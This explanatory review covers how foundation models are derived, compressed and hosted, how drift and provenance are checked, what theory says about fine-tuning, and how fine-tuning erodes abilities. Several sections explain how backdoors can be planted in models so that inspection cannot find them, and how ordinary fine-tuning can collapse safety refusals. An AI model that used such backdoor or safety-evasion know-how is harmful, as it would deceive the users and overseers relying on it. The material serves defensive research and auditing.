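# Capability drift, model provenance and supply-chain checks in foundation models

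## How models are built from other models, and what can change

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once, on a very broad collection of text, images or other data, so that others can adapt it to particular jobs. Most chatbots, coding assistants and medical question-answering tools start from one. Few organisations can afford to train their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most builders therefore download a model that someone else trained, or rent one over the internet, and adapt it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository.

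The result is a supply chain in which the final buyer faces three risks. The model may no longer behave like the one its original developer tested. Its provenance, meaning the documented or verified origin and history of a model or dataset, may be incomplete or wrong. The company that runs the model may also change it after the buyer has finished checking it.

### Pretraining and adaptation

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Weeks or months of this produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions unreliably. Adapting the base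 model to a narrower job takes far less data because the grammar and facts already in its weights remain useful, an effect called transfer learning.

Full fine-tuning is the simplest way to adapt a base model into a new one, called a derivative. The derivative starts with the base model's weights. The builder then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and every weight can change.

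Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a scaling constant. Full fine-tuning of an m-by-n matrix trains mn numbers. LoRA trains mr + rn, according to the count in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), where r (the rank) is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that makes 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and fell behind once the data exceeded what the addition could hold. The parent's weights survive intact, and the addition (the "adapter") can travel as a separate small file. One server can hold many adapters at once, so two customers whose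 requests run on the same base file may be using models that behave quite differently.

Preference training also starts from the parent model's weights. People, or another AI model, mark which of several replies is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One version gives the model a numerical reward for good replies. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse replies. Developers use both to shape tone, obedience and refusals.

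Quantization rounds a model's weights to store each one in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It involves no further training.

Merging combines several derivatives of one base model. The usual method, described in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), subtracts the base model's weights θ₀ from each fine-tuned model's weights θᵢ to get a "task vector" τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, then adds scaled task vectors back to the base. With two models and a scale of one half each, the result is the average of the two sets of weights, the case that *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) examines. The merged model inherits from both parents, but it can be worse than either, because when the two represent their inputs differently, the average matches neither.

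Distillation is different because a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Sometimes the student's developer also has access to the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a medical model on such probabilities from teacher models. But plain text can be enough. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) used solutions that any paying user could see to distill two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

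A model can start from one company's weights and learn its way of reasoning from another company's model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on about 800,000 training samples, some 600,000 of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of its own R1 model. Someone who compared only the weights of the Llama versions would find the connection to Meta but could easily miss the one to DeepSeek.

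### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer its doctors' questions and picks one from a real line of models. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B, a base model with eight billion weights, and trained it further to follow instructions, producing Llama 3 8B Instruct. The Abu Dhabi company M42 then made a medical derivative. *Med42-v2* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) reports that M42 fine-tuned the 8B model on about 1.4 billion tokens, with roughly a quarter of the data non-medical, and then ran three rounds of DPO.

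Average scores on medical exams changed only slightly. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Meta's Instruct model answered 61.6% correctly and M42's model answered 62.8% correctly. M42 deliberately made a bigger change by training its model to answer clinical questions, which general-purpose models often avoid as a precaution. A hospital could sensibly want this, but if it relied on Meta's own safety tests, it would be relying on behaviour that M42 had set out to change.

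The model's ancestry is also less clear than it looks. Christophe and colleagues list the parent as "Llama3-8B" in their overview table, but their text says they fine-tuned the Instruct versions. A hospital that copied the table into its records would register the wrong parent. Some of the DPO data also consisted of replies written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a French company's model, and ranked by another model, so a family tree based on weights would not include Mistral.

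Compressing a model to fewer bits can also change its accuracy. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) reports that this same M42 model scored 61.0% on MedQA at 16 bits, 61.2% at 8 bits and 56.9% at 4 bits. After testing five models of similar size, the paper concludes that 8-bit copies were "universally safe". That did not hold for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of models on questions about the files of 183 patients. Llama's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1% at 8 bits, yet was 92.1% at 4 bits. Since compression to 8 bits should do less damage than compression to 4, the particular compression scheme or software probably caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a hospital can infer little about a compressed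 model's accuracy from the number of bits alone.

Some of these numbers are suspect. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions with four options each, Christophe and colleagues report 61.3% for the M42 model. Twagirayezu and Mitra report 27.2% for the same model uncompressed, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 17.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is below it. A fault in how the test posed the questions or read the answers seems a more likely cause of these low scores than a lack of medical knowledge, so the large MedMCQA losses that Twagirayezu and Mitra attribute to compression are weak evidence of its effect. Measuring a change between two models requires running both through the same test in the same way.

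A model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls answers that go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression "flips". Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, but they still matter to people who rely on individual answers, such as doctors. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports 265 flips among 9,000 answers from a 4-bit model that answers questions about images, while accuracy barely changed.

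Finally, the hospital hires a hosting company to run the chatbot. The hospital no longer handles the file. It sends text to a named service and gets text back, but the name may not identify what is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which one host, Together AI, serves in a stated 4-bit format and another, Groq, serves at an undisclosed precision. The model behind a name can also change if the name is an alias, which points to whichever version is current, rather than a snapshot identifier, which names one fixed version. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it pointed to ten successive releases.

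### The layers of a deployed system

The weights are one part of what the doctors would use. Abraham and Bucknall divide a deployed service into three layers. The model layer is the weights, including any compression applied to them. The system layer is everything the operator puts around the weights: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters that block certain inputs or outputs, the documents the system can look up, the tools it can call, and the software that routes each request to a model. The surface layer is the product that a person or program uses, such as a chat window or a programming interface (API). GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

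A provider can change behaviour at any layer. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently depending on where a customer buys it. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues added just one worked example to the prompt, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.6% to 69.5%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B rose from 91.1% to 92.3%. An operator can also steer a model by editing its internal signals as it runs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) groups this technique with prompting because both leave the weights unchanged. A silent update occurs when a provider changes any of these things in a way that affects behaviour and does not disclose the change publicly.

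For the hospital, then, a perfect inspection of the M42 file would cover one layer out of three.

### Three meanings of drift

People use the word "drift" for different things. One is the difference between a derivative model and its parent. For example, the M42 model will answer questions that a general-purpose model would avoid. Anyone who has both models can measure this difference at any time by testing them side by side.

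A hosted service can also change over time. Testers compare its current behavior with its behavior at an earlier date, usually with output-only access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies but can't see the weights. If nobody saved the old replies and the provider has withdrawn the old version, testers can't make this comparison.

Both of these are capability drift, which is a change in what a model can do, or does by default, measured against a base model or an earlier date. Often a model improves at some tasks and gets worse at others. Between versions 1 and 1.5 of Google's small MedGemma model, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1% on MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, but fell from 73.4% to 67.6% on PubMedQA, which draws its questions from research abstracts. A hospital whose alias moved from the old version to the new would have received both changes. Google also revised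 its test prompts between the versions, so part of each gap may come from the testing.

In input drift, the model does not change, but its accuracy falls because the data it receives has changed. For example, a hospital might adopt a new record template or begin treating different patients. The Finnish study gives a rough idea of the effect, though it compared records of different lengths and did not follow a hospital over time. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 96.9% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of patient records and 91.8% on the longest. Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that the long records also belonged to different patients and came with a different mix of questions, so length alone may not explain the drop.

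To staff on the ward, all of these changes look the same, because they see only that the chatbot has got worse. The easiest way to tell input drift from a changed service is to keep a fixed set of old questions and ask them again. If the answers score as well as before, the inputs have probably changed. If they score worse, the provider may have changed the service.

### Four questions about a model

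Before installing the M42 model, the hospital's technical staff might ask whether the file is unaltered, who published it, what it descends from, and how it behaves. Each question requires a different kind of check.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In practice any edit, however small, produces a different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether a file has been altered. Matching hashes show only that two files are identical. The 4-bit copy of the M42 model descends directly from the original but has a completely different hash, and an operator who attaches a LoRA adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the base file.

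Digital signatures help users check who published a model by tying the file to whoever holds a particular secret key or account. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google argued that developers should sign models after training so that users can confirm they have exactly what the trainer uploaded. Google acknowledged that a signature leaves other questions open, such as which data went into the model. A careless or malicious developer can also sign a bad model.

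Lineage is the part of provenance that covers which model comes from which. Most public information about it comes from tags that uploaders fill in themselves, and the M42 case shows that even a careful team can leave the parent ambiguous. Researchers can also compare weights or outputs statistically. Even when the parent is confirmed, the derived model may behave differently from it. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that two models share a parent, since distillation can make one model behave like another without inheriting its weights.

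People can establish a model's behaviour only by testing it, and only for the inputs they try. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular input is present, so it can go undetected in any test that doesn't include that input. Access to the model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because in Google's judgement, inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone has injected bad behaviour.

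### Telling a change from chance

Most of these checks produce a number that needs interpreting. For example, the M42 model's accuracy on the 1,273 questions in MedQA was 61.0% before 4-bit compression and 56.9% after it. Compression may have made the model worse at questions of this kind, or the two copies may be equally good at them and the original scored higher on this set by chance.

A hypothesis test begins by assuming the dull explanation, that there is no real difference, and asks how surprising the result would then be. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is √(p(1−p)/n). That gives about 1.4 percentage points for each copy and, when the two combine, about 1.9 for the gap between them. The observed gap of 4.1 points is 2.1 times that size. If the copies really were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction,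 would turn up about 3.5% of the time. This is the p-value, 0.035. It does not mean that there is a 3.5% chance the copies are equal; it describes how often luck alone would produce such a result. (Because both copies answered the same questions, a paired test that looks only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong would be sharper. Saukkoriipi and colleagues used one.)

Testers commonly raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, which means that 5% of tests on an unchanged model will raise a false alarm. That rate may be tolerable for a single decision, but a hospital that ran the test every day with fresh questions would get about 18 alarms a year from a model that never changed.

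A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random true case above a random false one. Suppose the hospital measures accuracy drops of 4.1, 2.0 and 0.5 points for three compressed copies, and drops of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 points for three untouched copies, using fresh questions each time. The compressed copy shows the larger drop in eight of the nine possible pairings of a compressed copy with an untouched one, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An alarm set at a drop of one point would catch two of the three compressed copies and wrongly flag one of the three untouched ones.

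A test with a high AUC can still be useless for searching when true cases are rare. If an investigator used a test with a 1% false-alarm rate to look for relatives of one model among all 1.86 million on Hugging Face, it would flag around 18,600 unrelated models.

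## What theory says about fine-tuning and hidden behaviour

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test, but it applies only to models that meet its assumptions. Theorists have mostly proved such results for models far simpler than a chatbot. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its M42 model on twenty discharge letters to teach it the house style. It would want to know what else will change, and whether an expert with access to the weights could rule out a backdoor. There are theoretical results on both questions, and most are discouraging.

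### Why a local edit spreads

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on a few examples must also change its answers on other inputs.

The argument starts from gradients. The gradient at an input lists how much the model's output would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights by adding up multiples of the gradients at the training examples. If the model outputs a single number, training on twenty examples can move its billions of weights in only about twenty independent directions. The effect on other inputs depends on how strongly the model's answers to them respond to movement in those directions.

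The overlap, γ, measures that response. Take a step of length one in a direction v that training can use, and average the squared change in output over the inputs of the original task. The smallest average that any such direction gives is γ²:

γ² = min over v of E[(Jₓ·v)²]

Here Jₓ is the gradient at input x and E is the average over the original task's inputs. If γ is large, any change that training makes to the weights disturbs the original task.

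A model with two weights shows how a small fine-tuning update can change the output on the original task substantially or not at all, depending on the input. Let the output be ax₁ + bx₂, with a = 1 and b = −1. On the input (10, 10) the model outputs 0, and its builder wants 0.2. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (10, 10), so training raises both weights equally. Raising each by 0.01 is enough, since 10 × 1.01 − 10 × 0.99 = 0.2. Suppose the original task is the input (10, 9). The output rises from 1 to 1.19, so a 1% change in each weight changed the output by 19%. If the original task were (10, −10) instead, the output would stay at 20.

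The step was about 0.014 long in both cases. A step of length one in the same direction would change the output on (10, 9) by 13.4 and leave the output on (10, −10) unchanged, so γ is 13.4 for the first input and 0 for the second. Multiplying 13.4 by 0.014 gives the change of 0.19.

For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output on the original task, and prove that

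spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

where ‖r₀‖ is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the most that the outputs on the fine-tuning examples can change per unit step, and c is a positive constant. In the two-weight example, ‖r₀‖ is 0.2 and σ is 14.1, which again gives 0.19 inside the brackets.

The proof assumes few examples and a smooth model, so that the weights stay close to where they started and the gradients barely change. Earlier theorists used this closeness to show that training behaves well, while Awasthi and colleagues use it to show how training changes the model's answers. The weights must move at least ‖r₀‖/2σ to correct the errors. Nearly all of that movement is in the directions available at the start, and because of the overlap, it changes the answers.

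They also ran experiments on small synthetic models. In a model with a single attention layer (a basic component of language models), average spillover rose from about 0.006 to 0.149 as the two groups of inputs went from sharing no directions to sharing all of them. Penalising movement away from the old weights kept the new weights much closer to them, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. Another experiment found more spillover on inputs further from the fine-tuning data. This is weaker evidence because the distant inputs were also larger, and larger inputs make a model's outputs change more anyway.

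The theorem uses squared error, whereas language models usually train on next-token prediction. The bound also weakens as examples are added, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction available. It could be informative for twenty discharge letters but not for the 1.4 billion tokens that M42 used. Even when γ is low, spillover could still be large, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. Spillover includes any change, even an improvement.

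### Distance moved is a poor gauge of damage

Developers often use the distance between a derivative model's weights and the base model's as a warning sign of lost abilities. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that this measure is unreliable because models whose weights had moved about equally far could differ widely in how much general ability they kept.

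The paper's explanation is "trajectory lock-in". Under fixed training conditions, runs with different stabilising methods tended to follow the same path when error on the new task was plotted against general ability throughout training. Many of those methods changed only how fast a model moved along the path. A builder who adopts one and then trains until the model does equally well on the new task may lose just as much general ability as before. To leave the path, training had to shift towards directions in which the loss curves more gently.

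Other experiments also suggest that the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights matters more than the distance. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) examined one layer across 68 fine-tuned checkpoints and linked lost abilities to disturbance of the internal signals that general test questions activate. One method, which rotates the weights, can move them far without disturbing those signals much. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a common reinforcement-learning method with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Evolution strategies moved the weights further, but in the easier of two settings they raised average scores on five unrelated tasks, while the reinforcement-learning method lowered them. Abdi and colleagues had earlier reported severe forgetting under evolution strategies, but that result came from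 one model and one unrelated benchmark.

### Avoiding the safety directions

If the direction of a weight change matters, an obvious precaution is to find the directions that affect safety and prevent training from changing the weights along them. This looks easy because, if 1,000 directions out of eight billion matter, a random step has on average only one part in eight million of its squared length along them.

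Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance is false, because training can start at right angles to the safety directions and then bend towards them. Suppose two weights, a and b, both start at 0, safety depends only on b, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training moves only a. But as a grows, the gradient gains a component along b. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage to safety grows with the square of b, it grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

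Their theorem gives the same fourth-power law for large models that meet three conditions:

- Safety depends on a small number of directions in which a short step changes the model's replies sharply.
- The first fine-tuning step is nearly at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes later steps into them.

The theorem also assumes smoothness and covers only the early part of training. Its main version assumes that the base model already behaves exactly as its developer intended. Within those limits, the fourth power would explain why safety seems to hold for a while and then fail suddenly.

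The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if the third condition holds, and they did not measure that condition in a real model because doing so takes too much computation. They did find evidence for the first condition. They also built a score for how far fine-tuning had moved a model into the sensitive directions, which mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones with full fine-tuning but not with LoRA. Two of their LoRA runs on a small Llama model scored 1.10 on a five-point harmfulness scale, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning, although they write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

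The theorem also covers only ordinary gradient descent that starts in a safe direction, so it does not rule out every defence. In the example above, a method that removed the b component at every step would keep b at zero. Springer and colleagues reply that in real models the sensitive directions rotate during training, so the method would have to keep finding them. That is plausible, but in their proof they treat the rotation as a minor correction and do not show that it defeats such a method.

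Other work supports a role for curvature but does not settle the mechanism. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* took a fine-tuned model with 70 million weights and resumed training on general text. The more concentrated the earlier fine-tuning data had been, the more curvature contributed to the loss of the fine-tuned behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by contrast, found that safety training left the model's safety geometry flatter. Harmless fine-tuning then concentrated sharpness in the late layers, breaking the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. On that account, developers should monitor the late layers. Avoiding examples whose gradients conflict with safety would not be enough, because randomly chosen examples did comparable damage.

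### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The damage discussed so far is accidental, but a dishonest trainer could deliberately plant a backdoor and hide it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

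"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a bank that outsources the training of a classifier may have no way to find out whether it contains a backdoor. If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm with access only to outputs can find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions disagree. For two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer and built on random features, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. The proofs work by reduction: anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers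 believe is infeasible.

An inspection that finds nothing therefore cannot, in general, show that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some of these backdoors survive it. They suggest that the trainer could instead prove that it ran the agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers. This suits a customer who is renting computing power better than it suits the hospital, which also relies on M42's judgement about how to train.

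The theorem for weight access does not extend to large language models, and neither theorem shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor. The key may also be less useful than it seems. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the key's owner.

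Bogdanov and colleagues' result covers deep networks, but only those with a fixed random first layer and tight limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Networks with the backdoor are statistically so similar to those without it that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing at telling them apart. They also see a benign use, in which the trainer reveals the secret behind the backdoor to prove that it made the model, a proof of provenance that nobody else could forge.

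Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only insert bad examples into the training data has less power than one who controls the training. If training can learn the secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with access to the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for an easy rule and stayed at chance for a hard one. The argument doesn't apply to the 2022 backdoors, because the trainer hides the secret in the random numbers or the weights instead of in the labels. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of the trigger in use, which a hospital might get only after an attack.

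### Defence without detection

A defender may be able to catch a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, without having found the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. The defender can use other inputs to predict what the model should answer, and raise an alarm if the actual answer differs. This works when the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The paper also proves, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for general computer circuits. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect all large networks. Efficient defences may still exist for the networks people actually train.

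*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove a backdoor's effect without looking for the backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. For example, if the right answer is always 2x but a backdoored model answers 0 when x is 5, the defender can estimate the answer at 5 by asking about 3 and 4, getting 6 and 8, and extending the line to 10. In the full method, the defender picks random points on a line through the real input, repeats the process and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

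The method works with output-only access, so a customer could in principle use it on a hosted model. In its basic form, however, extending the line magnifies ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input features. The method also requires the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. A simple risk score might qualify, but a chatbot's written advice to a doctor follows no such formula.

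## Fine-tuning experiments on abilities and working habits

Theory suggests that training a model for one task will change its answers on others, but it rarely predicts which abilities will suffer, so researchers test a model, train it further and test it again. McCloskey and Cohen described the basic problem in 1989 in networks trained on one task after another. It became known as catastrophic forgetting, and for decades researchers measured it as a fall in accuracy on the old task or, later, as a loss of facts.

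That was enough for an image classifier, which does one thing, but a hospital chatbot can get worse in more ways. It could keep all its medical knowledge and still start ignoring the requested format, losing track of a conversation or citing the wrong document.

### What CapTrack measures

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, extend "forgetting" to any drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, its habits or its reliability. They sort 28 existing benchmarks into three groups:

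- CAN is what a model can do when prompted well. It includes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to cope with rewording or another language.
- WILL is what a model does by default, such as whether it attempts an answer, how much the answer covers and how long it is.
- HOW is how reliably a model carries out instructions, including keeping to a format, using tools, remembering earlier turns and citing sources.

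The researchers trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. The models' developers had already trained all seven to follow instructions, as Meta had done with the likely parent of the hospital's M42 model. Some runs used instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce reference answers, on 60,000 examples. Others used DPO, the preference method described earlier, on 126,000 examples, and some applied DPO after instruction fine-tuning. About half of each dataset was general material.

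CapTrack's scores are relative changes from the starting model. A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, 1–5% as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major and more than 20% as catastrophic. This scale favours models that start with high scores, because a five-point drop is a moderate loss from 90 points (5.6%) but a major one from 30 (16.7%).

Each trained model differs from its starting model only in the extra training, and both answer the same questions under the same settings. A change too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the training. But Thede and colleagues chose the models and training recipes, so their results can't show how common such losses are among the derivatives people use.

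One example is a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, trained on legal data. Its score rose 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 0.7% on a test of following instructions. But its score fell 16.4% on multilingual tests, which include school mathematics in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. If the starting model had answered 80% of the multilingual questions correctly, the new one would answer about 67%. A law firm that ran only the first two tests would miss this loss.

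The firm would also see little measured benefit. The same model's score on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% under every training recipe. Thede and colleagues say that public benchmarks may capture only part of what the training was meant to improve. That may be right, but there is still better evidence for the loss than for the gain.

### Which training does the damage

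Instruction fine-tuning lowered the average score by 12.7% and DPO by about 2.5% when Thede and colleagues matched the two methods for number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The matching matters because the main runs used a learning rate five times higher for instruction fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's constant comparison of the model with a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large changes. In a smaller trial, a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO lowered scores by about 4%.

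Working habits changed the most, and the size of the change depended heavily on the model family. These are average changes after instruction fine-tuning on legal data:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expected points covered | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

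Qwen lost multilingual ability after fine-tuning, although it looks like the safe choice. Llama's multilingual ability fell by 29.4%, while Gemma's barely changed. Citation scores fell in all three families, by 4.6% to 8.2%. The models still formatted citations properly but cited the wrong source more often, an error a busy doctor could easily miss. Larger models did not consistently forget less, though smaller models lost more on citations.

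The comparison between model families is weaker evidence than the comparison between training methods, because the developers had already trained these models in different, undisclosed ways and the relative scale makes families with high starting scores look more stable.

Some of the "forgetting" might be welcome. In one test, Thede and colleagues cut the question off the end of a long prompt. After instruction fine-tuning, Gemma's score for attempting a response fell by 54.9% because the models increasingly refused. A hospital may prefer a refusal to a guess, and may also prefer shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be good or bad depending on the use.

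Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning repaired some of the losses. Llama's deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score could reflect superficial habits such as padding.

The Llama model with eight billion weights, trained on medical data with instruction fine-tuning and then DPO, is the closest match to M42's recipe. An AI judge preferred its replies to the starting model's on only 8.9% of questions from a medical advice forum after instruction fine-tuning alone, and on 86.5% after DPO. A large gain was to be expected, because the DPO data contained preferences about replies to the same kind of question. On a test of recognising causal claims in research papers, instruction fine-tuning alone raised the model's score by 17.5%, but after DPO it scored 49.2% below the starting model.

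### Counting lost answers one by one

Fine-tuning can flip individual answers, as compression does. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls right-to-wrong flips forgetting and wrong-to-right flips backward transfer.

Some answers change between right and wrong by chance, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these changes. Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 160 answers going wrong and 60 going right. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so its 200 original errors imply about 67 lucky guesses. With an error rate of 30% after training, about 20 of those would become errors by chance. That leaves 140 forgotten answers, or 14% of the questions. The same correction reduces backward transfer from 6% to 4%.

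The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a model that guessed an answer correctly will later get the same question wrong at its overall error rate, here 30%. But the model will often have to guess again, and its guesses are wrong 75% of the time.

Harmon and colleagues used the method to compare nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on about 100 sets of questions. Forgetting was mostly low (below 10%) or moderate (10–20%). Base models lost some knowledge after instruction tuning, especially about culture, but improved substantially in mathematics. Further reasoning training on small datasets changed little. With large datasets the results were mixed, and models trained narrowly on code forgot the most. Larger models usually forgot less, contrary to the CapTrack results.

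These results are milder than CapTrack's, partly because Harmon and colleagues tested mainly knowledge and reasoning, while many of CapTrack's worst losses were in habits. Their study is also closer to practice because it tests models that developers released. But the data, methods and amount of training varied from pair to pair, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference. The 30 well-known pairs are also not a representative sample of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

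### Erased or suppressed

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the relevant knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues read individual replies, they found that some coding models buried the answer in Python code and others did not choose an option by its letter.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning in small models trained to count letters. In one experiment, they took a model that could count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. It seemed to have lost its ability to count a's, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought much of that ability back. Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin change on top of an intact ability a "wrapper".

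Models retrained on the original task recovered the old skill within 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on their pretraining data, while a control model that had never learned the skill needed about 4,500.

In a similar test, Jain and colleagues trained models that write children's stories to stop including plot twists. In one version, only 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the model that had originally written twists and 31% for the control. The control caught up only by 3,000 steps.

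These experiments suggested that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities, but later work found that it can go on to erase them. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model's internal signals differed between coherent and scrambled French until about 100 steps into the English-only training, although it had largely stopped writing French well before then. The model recovered French immediately if the language returned to the training data before that point, but its ability to relearn French dropped sharply afterwards.

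The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppression comes from a steady push, so after t steps the weights have moved a distance of about ηt. Erasure comes from random jitter, whose steps partly cancel, so the weights move only about η√t. To move the weights a distance d, suppression therefore needs about d/η steps and erasure about (d/η)². Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression but quadruples the time to erasure. Luo and colleagues confirmed both patterns in models trained on an artificial grammar, using three learning rates.

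This may explain why the abilities in the 2024 experiments were so easy to revive. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, which would have greatly delayed erasure. But the 100-step figure does not apply to a model like M42's. Luo and colleagues saw the two stages only in limited cases in coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

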